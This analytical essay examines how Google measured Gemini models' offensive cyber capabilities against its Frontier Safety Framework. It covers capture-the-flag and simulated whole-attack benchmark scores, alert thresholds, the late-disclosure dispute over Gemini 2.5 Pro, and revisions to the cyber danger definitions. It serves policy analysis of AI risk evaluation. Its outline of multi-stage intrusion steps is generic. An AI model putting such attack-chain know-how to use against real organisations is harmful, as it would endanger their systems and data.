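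We can still make a crude estimate by using the average cost shares from the expert survey and assuming that each solve rate equals the fraction of cost saved. Malware development then cuts the cost of weaponization by 30%, and the costs of reconnaissance and exploitation fall by 11% and 6%. Operational security cuts the cost of installation and of command and control by 40%, since Google thought it most relevant to those stages. The costs of delivery and actions on objectives don't change. The total cost falls by about 17%, a 1.2-fold saving. The assumption is too rough for this figure to mean much by itself, but it would have to be very far off for Gemini 2.0 Flash to have come near a tenfold saving.

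A proper conversion takes much more work, as a later project shows. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of different attacks, with steps taken from ATT&CK. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. They first estimated these values for a world with little or no AI. For one model, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the values would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For all nine risk models, the researchers used language models in the role of experts.

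The results suggested that current AI increases risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But the experts' estimates varied widely, especially for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and they varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models often predicted much less uplift than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

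That experience somewhat supports Google's decision to stop at a heatmap. A precise cost score in 2025 would have combined uncertain cost estimates with small test samples, and readers might have trusted it too much. But Google's own danger level referred to a reduction in cost. Without even a rough score and a range around it, outsiders could not see how far a model was from that level or find the assumption they disagreed with. Murray and colleagues published their uncertain numbers partly so that readers could do the latter.

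Defenders may need only a rough ranking of which attack stages AI will make easier first. Google proposed that security teams use the results to imitate attackers who have AI. A team could take the known habits of APT42, an Iranian state-backed espionage group that relies on elaborate deception to get into its targets' networks, and work out which of its steps a model would make easier. It could then rehearse that attack and see which defences make it harder again. The team can do this if it knows, say, that reconnaissance is likely to get easier sooner than exploitation, even without knowing how much easier either will get.

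### The key skills benchmark

Google very probably reused these challenges, except for the two trivial ones, as the key skills benchmark in *Gemini 2.5*. That benchmark has 48 challenges from an outside vendor, and its counts of eight easy, 28 medium and 12 hard match those in the first test. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved nine of the 48 in that test.

Two skill categories changed. Tool development replaced malware development, and tool usage (the use of common and specialist software for routine steps in an attack) replaced vulnerability exploitation. Reconnaissance and operational security stayed. The new list is closer to an attacker's everyday work, but the change makes the skill scores from the two reports difficult to compare.

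Google used the benchmark as a proxy for Cyber Uplift Level 1, reasoning that "even partial automation" of these skills could reduce the resources needed for sophisticated attacks. That is true, and a reason to take rising scores seriously. But as the hospital example showed, a partly automated attack can still require much of the original resources. A high score would show that a model could help at many stages, but Google would still have to judge whether the overall reduction in resources reached tenfold.

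## Gemini 2.5 Pro passes the alert threshold

In spring 2025, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to pass the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, but that it had not reached the level itself or Cyber Autonomy Level 1.

### The scores

Google ran the model on its three older suites and on the 48 key skills challenges. The model worked without human help, using Bash and Python, and had between 5 and 30 attempts at each older challenge and 30 to 50 at each key skills challenge. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* gives these scores:

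| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older suites | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key skills benchmark | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

In both rows "hard" means the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional, yet the model solved half of the hard key skills challenges and almost none of the hard Hack the Box machines. The most likely reason is that a Hack the Box machine requires a long series of steps. The key skills challenges test individual bottleneck tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, as Google explained in its later report on Gemini 3 Pro.

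"Professional" is also only a difficulty label. The technical report gives no scores or completion times for human professionals on the same challenges, so it does not show that the model matched their performance.

Even so, Google wrote that the model showed "surprisingly high aptitude" on the hard key skills challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 27 of the 48 challenges, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved nine of what were very probably the same 48. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more attempts, but this explains little of the gap, since most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's successes came from a few challenges that it could solve fairly reliably. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Pro instead, but that comparison is less exact because Google left out five challenges for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

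The scores in the technical report were the third set that Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this benchmark. The first two appeared in a model card dated 9 May 2025.

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 6 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| 6 May | 5 | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| Up to 5 June | 7 | 14 | 6 | 27 |

Some of this change is probably due to chance. The easy score fell from six to five and then rose to seven, and the model is unlikely to have lost a college-level skill in April and regained it in May. If a model solves a challenge in 2% of its attempts, the challenge has about a 64% chance of counting as solved after 50 attempts, so two identical runs would give different results nearly half the time. The rise from four hard challenges to six could therefore reflect a better model, luck or both.

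The March version had already passed the alert threshold, with only four hard challenges solved. Google announced the alert before it published the result of six out of 12, but the technical report puts the two together, so readers could easily assume that solving half the hard challenges triggered the alert.

### Why an alert but not the level

Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Cyber Autonomy Level 1 because it could not "consistently complete" about half of the medium and hard challenges. The proportion is right, but the word "consistently" is misleading. The model never solved 20 of the 40 medium and hard challenges in the key skills benchmark, despite dozens of attempts at each. How consistently it solved the other 20 is unknown, because one success was enough to count a challenge as solved.

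This argument had become weaker since Gemini 2.0, because a model that can do some professional-level tasks alone may already have most of the skills needed to attack weakly defended organisations. It was still unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could combine those skills into a complete attack. Its single success on Hack the Box suggests that it usually could not, but Google did not report results from simulations of complete attacks until Gemini 3 Pro.

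Cyber Uplift Level 1 covered more damaging attacks but required less independence from the model. The model had to cut its users' costs for high-impact attacks by at least a factor of ten. Under the definitions in the May model card's footnotes, high-impact attacks included stealing sensitive data from well-defended organisations and causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. The saving was relative to what attackers could do with the AI technology and tools of 2024, so help that older models already gave did not count.

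Google's reasoning about this level had three steps:

1. The model did better than earlier ones at several phases of real attacks, but its abilities were still limited.
2. It struggled with many of the hard challenges, which Google considered the most representative of real attacks.
3. It therefore could not yet cut the cost of such attacks tenfold.

Google did not explain how the second step connects to the third. Presumably the idea is that if a model fails at much of the difficult work, people still have to do it, and that work accounts for most of the cost.

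The second step also changed slightly as the scores rose. In May, when the model had solved four of the 12 hard challenges, Google wrote that it struggled with "most" of them. In June, when it had solved six, Google wrote "many". Both descriptions are accurate, but Google drew the same conclusion each time and did not say how few failures would have changed that conclusion.

An alert concerns future models more than the one tested. Google called it "possible" that revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model that reached Cyber Uplift Level 1.

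The alert was a warning, and Google attached no probability to it. Google assessed that neither Deep Think in August nor Gemini 3 Pro in November reached the level. That does not make the alert a mistake, because an early warning is meant to come before anyone is sure of the danger. A threshold that never produced alerts like this one would probably be set too close to the level.

Google had also become slightly more cautious about what staying below a threshold meant. It wrote in the May card that it "can assume" models developed before the next regular test would not reach the level, but in the June report only that they were "unlikely" to.

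### No published number

Google does not appear to have published this threshold as a number. The model cards and the technical report show that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it, but they do not give the score a model needed or the test that counted. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google defined alert thresholds only in words.

If the threshold was a score on the key skills benchmark, 21 out of 48 was enough to pass it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 9 presumably was not. But Google may instead have looked only at the medium and hard challenges, or at particular skills, or combined the scores with expert judgement.

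Google disclosed more about its threshold for machine learning research, another area that the Framework covers. It explained that the threshold was a specific average score over all the challenges, set above human performance because the tasks were unusually easy for AI. It did not disclose that score either.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, thought the cyber results were low enough to suggest that Google's models lacked dangerous capabilities, but criticised Google for not saying what its thresholds were or what would change its mind. The technical report added higher scores but did not address this criticism.

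The challenges should stay secret because the test would be worthless if a model had seen the answers in training. That reason does not apply to the threshold. Announcing that a model must solve, say, 20 of the 48 challenges to reach it would not help attackers or the model, and it would let outsiders see whether Google later raised the threshold.

### The response plan

Google's response plan had two parts, testing models' cyber abilities more often and speeding up mitigations.

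When Google released the 6 May version, it reran the key skills benchmark and found that the new version performed about as well as the March version and had not reached the level. It did not repeat its tests in the other risk areas, because the March version had not passed their alert thresholds. Google ran the key skills tests again for the June report and for Deep Think, so by 1 August it had published four sets of key skills results for models in the Gemini 2.5 family.

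The scores in the technical report cover versions up to 5 June, but Google's conclusion that no critical level had been reached covers versions up to 17 June. Google does not explain in the report whether it tested the last version separately or considered it too similar to need new tests.

The mitigations are much harder to assess, because Google described none that were specific to cyberattacks. It wrote in May and June that it had "accelerated" its efforts, and in August that it had "deployed mitigations". The August model card gives more detail about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which it lists several safeguards, including human review of suspicious use and teams that try to break the protections. Some of these may also have applied to cyberattacks, but outsiders could not tell from the published material what Google had built in response to the cyber alert,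 or whether it worked.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google announced it in May 2025 in a blog post also titled *Gemini 2.5*, and wrote that it was taking "extra time" for frontier safety evaluations and advice from safety experts. The model differed enough from Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google ran its full set of tests again. In the model card of 1 August, Google reported these cyber scores:

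| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older suites | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills benchmark | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Deep Think was the first Gemini model to complete the in-house suite, and it solved three Hack the Box challenges with only ten attempts at each. Google had made a few of the key skills challenges more realistic since the technical report, which also made them harder and lowered older models' scores. Deep Think did better than the Gemini 2.5 Pro versions on the revised challenges, though its score on the hard ones was below the six that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved before the revision.

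The revision was reasonable, but it meant that new scores could not be compared directly with earlier ones, just as the scores had become important. The published total is 27 of 48 for both models, so a reader might conclude that nothing had changed.

Google judged that Deep Think still met the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but had not reached either cyber level. It gave nearly the same reason as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model still struggled with the harder, more realistic challenges. Interim results from outside testers were consistent with this, showing cyber abilities similar to those of previous models. According to the card, Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think, which used a slightly different prompt from the one given to users, but did not think the differences affected its assessment.

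According to the card, which is clearer on this point than the technical report, cybersecurity experts reviewed the scores and individual transcripts after the tests and decided whether the model had reached the level. The number of captured flags was therefore only part of the evidence. An expert reading a transcript can see whether the model was one typing error away from success or had no idea what to do, and these failures have very different implications for a human attacker working with the model.

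### The dispute over late disclosure

People outside Google could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before they could learn of the alert.

- **Late March 2025:** Google released the model as an experimental version, without a safety report. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter article, pointed out that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety".
- **2 April:** A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.
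- **16 April:** Google published a short model card. It listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests performed but gave no cyber results and did not mention an alert. It promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".
- **9 May:** The revised model card contained the alert, the first scores and the response plan. It presents the results for the 6 May version as an update, so Google may have published the March results in another revision a little earlier.
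- **June:** Google published the technical report, with the higher scores and a fuller account of the tests.

The public therefore had access to the model for somewhere between three and about six weeks before Google disclosed the alert.

Critics argued that this broke promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of dangerous-capability tests where it was responsible to share them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about how it assessed risks and whether outsiders took part. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the April card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston thought the missing results suggested Google had not finished its safety tests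 before the release, and perhaps still had not. He thought it was also possible that Google had finished them but would not publish the results until all its users had the model.

Google called the charge that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said a detailed technical report would follow when the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. As Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

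The reply confirmed that the institute had been involved but left the timing unclear. The external tests described in the technical report used the 6 May version, which came more than a month after the first release, though other tests may have taken place earlier. The lawmakers had asked Google to publish exact testing dates for future models.

Much of the dispute is about whether a preview counts as a release. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model. Google tied its full report to general availability, and the passages of the pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline. For cyberattacks, the lawmakers' definition makes more sense, because an attacker can use a preview just as well as a finished product.

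The published documents also leave Bankston's suspicion unresolved. According to the April card, Google ran a range of tests before release, but none of the documents gives dates for the cyber tests. If Google had finished them by late March, it released the model knowing about the alert and did not disclose it for weeks. Otherwise, it released the model before knowing how close the model was to the level. Google judged that the model had not reached the level, so the delay probably did little direct harm, though it would have mattered far more if the result had been worse.

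### From half the hard challenges to "not reached"

Google was probably right that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1. The level requires a tenfold reduction in an attacker's work, and a rough calculation puts the model well short of that. The calculation assumes that the share of challenges the model solves equals the share of the work it removes. The model solved 27 of the 48 challenges, which would leave about 44% of the work, a 2.3-fold reduction. If it also halved the effort on the challenges it failed to solve, the reduction would be about 4.6-fold. To reach tenfold, it would have to remove more than three-quarters of the effort on those challenges.

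The 2024 baseline makes the standard even harder to meet. On the same assumption, Gemini 2.0 Flash already removed about 19% of the work, so the further reduction from Gemini 2.5 Pro would be less than twofold.

Twelve hard challenges are a small sample, but the uncertainty does not change Google's conclusion. If they were a random selection of similar tasks, solving six would be compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 79%. Even at 79%, the calculation gives less than a fivefold saving. Google's conclusion is also supported by later evidence that Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, failed all of Google's simulated whole attacks, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would very likely have failed them too.

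These calculations assume that every task costs the same, so they could understate the saving on an attack in which one step accounts for most of the cost. Scores for each of the four skills, which Google had published for Gemini 2.0 Flash, could have reduced this concern. Google gave only totals for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether its six successes on hard tasks were spread across the attack chain or concentrated at an expensive stage.

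A more basic gap is that Google tested the model alone, while Cyber Uplift Level 1 was about people who use it. The technical report describes no experiment in which attackers did the same work with and without the model.

The outside testers addressed this question more directly. According to the technical report, they looked at whether the model could make attackers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, deceiving people and planning attacks, and whether it could speed up repetitive work so they could operate on a larger scale. The testers built virtual company networks with simulated users and sometimes defences, and they could turn down the model's safety filters. Google chose and paid the testers, but they designed their own methods.

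Google published very little of what the testers found. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "a capable model for cybersecurity tasks" and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave no scores, did not name the testers and did not say how much time or money the model saved. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from February 2024, so the comparison shows little about the gain over the best tools available at the end of that year.

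Outsiders also can't check how well Google drew out the model's abilities. Google used what it called a simple harness, and the Palisade experiments had shown how much a better one can add. Stein-Perlman cites Google's tests of machine learning research as an example of how much the method can matter. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on those tests, then recalculated it as about 0.72 to account for multiple attempts. The cyber tests already allowed many attempts, so they did not have that problem.

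For the March version, Google used a mix of AI and human review to look for faults and cheating in its tests, and found nothing that it thought would invalidate the results. The May card lists the three older cyber suites among the tests Google checked this way, but not the key skills benchmark, on which the uplift judgement mostly depended.

The most important omission is how Google gets from test scores to costs. Google wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it had interpreted its test results using its expert cost estimates and estimates of how much AI could foreseeably automate. It has not published a calculation that applies these estimates to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether its experts thought the model offered a twofold saving or an eightfold one. Either would count as "not reached", but an eightfold saving would leave much less time to prepare.

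## How Google rewrote its cyber danger level, 2024 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework based its cyber standard on what an amateur could do with a model's help. In February 2025, version 2.0 replaced this with a tenfold cost reduction, the standard by which Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google dropped that standard in version 3.0 that September, within months of disclosing that the model had passed the alert threshold.

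| Version | Level for helping people attack | Level for automating attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" on organisations with limited security |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Significant help with high-impact attacks, giving "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" | Ability to "drastically reduce the cost" of whole attacks on such organisations |
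| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |

### What evidence each definition calls for

In version 1.0, Google called Cyber Uplift Level 1 "Cyber Enablement Level 1". It reasoned that severe attacks on important targets required expertise at every stage, and that a model good at writing, programming and using tools could get an amateur past the difficult steps.

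A controlled trial could test this. Researchers might ask 40 amateurs to disrupt a realistic copy of a power company's network and let half of them use the model. If eight of the 20 with the model succeeded and nobody else did, that would be strong evidence the model had reached the level. Google would still have to decide who counts as an amateur, since a computing student and someone who has never written a program would get very different results. To test the automation level, researchers could have the model attack copies of poorly defended networks on its own and count how many it broke into.

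In version 2.0, Google shifted its focus from amateurs to "fairly well-resourced" attackers, who might hit critical businesses, government bodies and infrastructure much more often if each attack cost them less. A natural way to test this would be to have some skilled teams carry out a simulated attack with the new model and others with the AI tools of 2024, Google's chosen baseline. If the teams with the older tools spent $1 million on average and the others spent $100,000 or less, the model would have reached the danger level for that attack. The trial would be expensive, but everyone could agree beforehand on what result would count.

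Version 3.0 requires evidence of a different kind. Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. In a simple model,

additional expected harm = N₁p₁D₁ − N₀p₀D₀

where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, p is the chance that each succeeds and D is the average damage when one does. The subscript 1 means a world with the model and 0 a world without generative AI, which Google made the new baseline in a footnote.

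A trial can measure how much a model speeds up an attack and give some idea of p, but it can't show how many more attacks people will attempt or how much damage those attacks will do. The last two are among the quantities that the experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed about most.

Google does not say how much harm counts as severe, either in version 3.0 or in the glossary it added to version 3.1, so there is no published figure to compare even a good estimate of harm with. It also left out the examples of high-impact attacks that it had given in version 2.0.

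Google's measurements changed less than its definition. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, two months after version 3.0, Google still used its cyber tests to estimate how much the model would reduce attackers' costs. Experts then decided whether the model had reached the level. The report does not explain how the experts convert a cost reduction into an amount of harm.

### One model under all three definitions

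Suppose a new model makes skilled attackers five times faster but gives amateurs no useful help.

Under version 1.0, a model could multiply the output of the world's best hackers without reaching either of Google's original cyber levels. Amateurs still couldn't carry out severe attacks, and the model would not have fully automated anything, because skilled people would still be doing part of the work.

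The model also falls short of Cyber Uplift Level 1 under version 2.0. Working five times faster cuts labour costs by 80%, so even an attack whose only cost was labour would become only five times cheaper. If a fifth of the original budget went on servers and stolen passwords, the total cost would fall to 36% of its original level, a 2.8-fold reduction. Using the 2024 baseline could make the saving smaller still. The model might, however, reach version 2.0's automation level. If it also made simple attacks on weakly defended organisations five times cheaper, Google would have to decide whether that reduction was "drastic", a term it did not define numerically.

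Under version 3.0, whether a model reaches the danger level depends on how attackers and defenders respond. For example, if skilled groups without generative AI would attempt 20 high-impact attacks a year, half would succeed, and each success would do $100 million of damage, the expected harm without generative AI would be $1 billion a year.

| Response to the model | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harm | Additional harm |
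|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers spend all the time they save on more attacks | 100 | 50% | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| A shortage of good targets limits them to twice as many attacks | 40 | 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Attacks double, but better defences halve the success rate | 40 | 25% | $1 billion | None |

The model's abilities are the same in every row. Google could reasonably conclude either that the model had reached the level or that it hadn't, depending on which row it believed and where it thought severe harm began. The newest definition can be the strictest of the three, because it could cover a model that versions 1.0 and 2.0 would not have covered, but it also gives Google by far the most discretion.

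### The end of Cyber Autonomy Level 1

Cyber Autonomy Level 1 does not appear in version 3.0, and Google did not explain its removal there. Version 1.0 had a separate level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, which Google removed in version 2.0. That time, Google explained in a footnote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the same risk.

The most likely reason appears in the announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. In it, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance. Google probably considered attacks on weakly defended organisations too small to qualify.

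Many small attacks can still do a lot of damage together. If a model ran ransomware attacks on dental practices without human help, ten thousand attacks at $20,000 each would cost the victims $200 million. Such a model would have reached Cyber Autonomy Level 1 under version 2.0. Under version 3.0, it would reach a cyber level only if Google treated a mass of small attacks as "high impact" and their total damage as severe.

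In version 3.1, Google introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe, a category that would suit this model well. The GovAI researcher explains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that a tracked level, unlike an alert threshold, marks a danger that matters in its own right. A model that reaches a tracked level needs a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk left after safeguards, but not a safety case.

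Google set one tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that can evade basic oversight. It set none for cyber, though it said it might add more tracked levels. Version 3.1 still appears to be the latest version, and Google had not added one for cyber by October 2026. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control, but only the critical level for cyber.

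The omission weakens one of version 3.1's rules for accepting risk. Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches no critical or tracked level, because it should then lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to "significant or severe" harm. But no cyber level covers significant harm, so a model can pass without anyone showing that it lacks those abilities. Google applies some safeguards to models below its critical levels, but the Framework would not require any specifically for the dental-practice model.

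### Security and release requirements

Google has tightened most of its requirements for models that reach the cyber level. Version 1.0 described several grades of security and of release safeguards but did not yet match them to particular dangers.

| Version | Security for the model's weights at the cyber level | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Not yet assigned | Not yet assigned |
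| 2.0 | Security Level 2 | Approved safety case before general availability |
| 3.0 | Security Level 2 | Approved safety case before any external release |
| 3.1 | Security Level 2+ | Approved risk assessment, including a safety case, before any external release |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google added the "2+" level to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Example measures include background checks, dedicated teams to watch for insider threats, checks for tampering with training data, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour.

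The omission of state hackers is awkward because Google acknowledges in the same passage that they might want to steal such a model. Google argues that stronger security would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile, since automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage from a theft. This is plausible in the long run, but a thief could use the model at once, and a hospital may take months to update its software.

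Under version 2.0, Google needed an approved safety case only for general availability, which it defined as a public release meant for production use without significant restrictions. An experimental preview like the one that started the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro would arguably not have needed one, even if the model had reached the cyber danger level. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to such previews.

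Google also made its rules for accepting risk firmer in version 3.1. Under version 3.0, the risk from a model at the cyber level was acceptable if, "for example", Google had met certain conditions on safeguards and security. Google removed "for example" in version 3.1, so the conditions read as requirements.

By contrast, Google weakened its commitment to pausing work on dangerous models. Under version 2.0, a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were ready, which was already weaker than the corresponding promise in version 1.0. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention such a pause, though Google can still refuse to release a model whose safety case is inadequate.

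### When other companies' models are as capable

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 let Google consider what other public models can do when judging whether the risk from a release is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Version 2.0 had a narrower provision, which let Google lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The later versions omit that condition about harm.

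Google decides whether a model has reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but can decide whether to release the model by comparing it with those already on the market. A model could therefore reach the level and still be released with fairly light safeguards because a competitor had released something similar.

This reasoning is sound for a single company. If attackers can already use an equally good model, withholding another one will stop few attacks and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But the reasoning fails when every company follows it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and strong safeguards on both would prevent 90 of the 100 attacks that criminals would otherwise carry out each year. If only one company has safeguards, the criminals use the other model and all 100 attacks go ahead. Each company can truthfully say that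 its own safeguards would achieve almost nothing, and if both go without them for that reason, 90 preventable attacks take place.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) acknowledged this problem, calling security a "collective-action problem" because one developer's precautions lose much of their value if the others don't take them. The Framework urges the whole industry to adopt similar protections, but its comparison rule gives each developer a reason to wait for the others.

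### Moving the alert threshold

Earlier versions already allowed Google to adjust its alert thresholds, presumably downwards, if models were improving so quickly that the safety buffer was no longer adequate. Version 3.1 keeps this provision and adds another. If a model has passed the threshold but Google judges that it is still distant from the critical level and that its risk is acceptable, the response plan may consist of updating the threshold, presumably upwards. Version 3.0 had instead suggested additional tests for a model that was still "quite distant" from the level.

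The new provision is useful because if a threshold turns out to be far too low, every later model will pass it and the alert will become uninformative. But it would also let Google postpone an alert indefinitely by raising the threshold each time a model passes it. If the threshold were 20 solved challenges and a model solved 21, Google could raise the threshold to 35. If the next model then solved 34, there would be no alert. Nobody outside Google would notice, because the company doesn't publish its cyber threshold.

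The provision also fits badly with the small gap that version 3.1 leaves between alert thresholds and critical levels. A model that has passed an alert threshold should be close to the critical level, unless Google set the threshold in the wrong place.

### Whether Google moved the goalposts

Google published version 3.0 about six months after releasing the first Gemini model to pass its cyber alert threshold. A developer that expects its next model to fail a test has an obvious motive to rewrite it, and this rewrite removed the only number in the definition. Under version 2.0, an independent laboratory could in principle have run a cost trial, found a twelvefold saving and shown that Google was wrong. Under version 3.0, Google could accept all of those measurements and still answer that the expected harm was not severe.

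The GovAI researcher also criticised version 3.1 for relying on internal judgement. A new standard can change results too, which may be why Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google described the new standard as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google defended its new approach as assessing the harm a model might add in the real world, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". It had already conceded in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far its critical levels translated into actual harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lends this some support, arguing that clear cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while old ones get patched, and because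 the same skills serve attackers and defenders. That point is correct, although the Forum is not a neutral judge, since it is an industry body to which Google belongs.

Google has the better argument on the definition itself. A twofold saving on ransomware against hospitals could do far more harm than a tenfold saving on an attack that hardly anyone wants to carry out. Version 2.0 would also have placed the model that makes experts five times faster below Cyber Uplift Level 1, no matter how many extra attacks it led to.

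There is also fairly good evidence that Google was not simply trying to remove the cyber alert. Gemini 3 Pro still met the alert threshold under the new rules. The new baseline makes the level easier to reach, because help that attackers were already getting from the models of 2024 now counts toward it. Google had also written in version 1.0 that it expected the Framework to "evolve substantially", and had already rewritten the cyber levels once before any model triggered an alert.

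The complaint about verification still stands, because a definition based on harm can be specific. Without giving attackers much help, Google could have said how many dollars of damage or days of disrupted services it considers severe, listed the attacks it has in mind, and published its estimates with wide ranges, as Murray and colleagues did. It could also have kept the tenfold saving as a warning sign alongside the new definition.

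Google could have addressed much of the suspicion about timing by judging one model under both definitions and publishing both results. Gemini 3 Pro, the first major model after the change, was the obvious candidate, but Google reported its result only under the new definition.

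## Gemini 3 Pro and the move to simulated whole attacks

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the key skills benchmark, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. That score put it above the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. But the model failed all 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Google took this as confirmation that it had not reached Level 1 itself.

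### From single skills to whole attacks

The original key skills challenges each test one bottleneck task. Google expected them to become too easy for models, so it worked with the same outside company on a harder and more realistic set. Each new challenge has several stages that must be completed in sequence, and the set covers all seven types of attack in Google's attack-chain framework. If each challenge simulates one type, at least one type has only a single challenge.

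In an invented example of a single-skill challenge, the model might receive the address of a file server and the name of a flaw in it, and have to write the exploit. In a whole-attack challenge, it might start with only a company's web address. It has to scan the company's systems, notice that the file server is out of date and break into it. It then has to map the internal network, find a database that nobody can reach from the internet, and exploit a second flaw to read the flag inside. Nobody tells the model which machine matters, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack.

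Google also retired its three older suites, saying they added little to the key skills results. That is true of InterCode and the in-house suite, which Gemini 2.5 models had nearly or completely solved. It is less obvious for Hack the Box, where the best Gemini 2.5 result was three of 13 machines. Those machines also require long sequences of steps, so a Gemini 3 Pro score on them would have helped readers compare results from the old tests and the whole-attack challenges.

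### Why the whole attacks decided the verdict

By November 2025 the hard single-skill challenges could no longer show whether a model had reached the level, because a score near the maximum gives very little information about the size of the uplift. On the crude assumption used earlier for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a model's solve rate equals the share of work it removes, solving six of the 12 challenges would halve the work and solving 11 would cut it to a twelfth. But if the 12 challenges were a random sample of similar tasks, 11 successes would be compatible with a true solve rate anywhere from 62% to 99.8%, so the work could fall by a factor of less than three or more than 400.

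The whole-attack challenges left plenty of room for higher scores, and they are closer to what the level describes, which since September 2025 has been uplift sufficient to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. They also expose unreliability that the single-skill challenges hide. With the 75 attempts that Google gave Gemini 3 Pro, a model that succeeds 3% of the time at each of four tasks would probably get credit for all four. If each attempt required completing all four in sequence, the model would succeed about once in 1.2 million attempts.

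So the two scores do not contradict each other. The zero also tells us roughly how unreliable the model was, if we assume that each whole attack has four equally difficult stages and that the model again had 75 attempts at each. (Google called these results preliminary and did not give a separate number of attempts for them.)

| Success rate at each stage | Success rate for the whole attack | Chance of at least one success in 75 attempts |
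|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 99% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 46% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.01% | Under 1% |

With a 30% chance of passing each stage, Gemini 3 Pro would almost certainly have completed at least one of the 13 attacks, while at 20% it would have failed all of them about a fifth of the time. It completed none, so it probably passed a typical stage less than about a quarter of the time, or else each attack included a stage it almost never passed.

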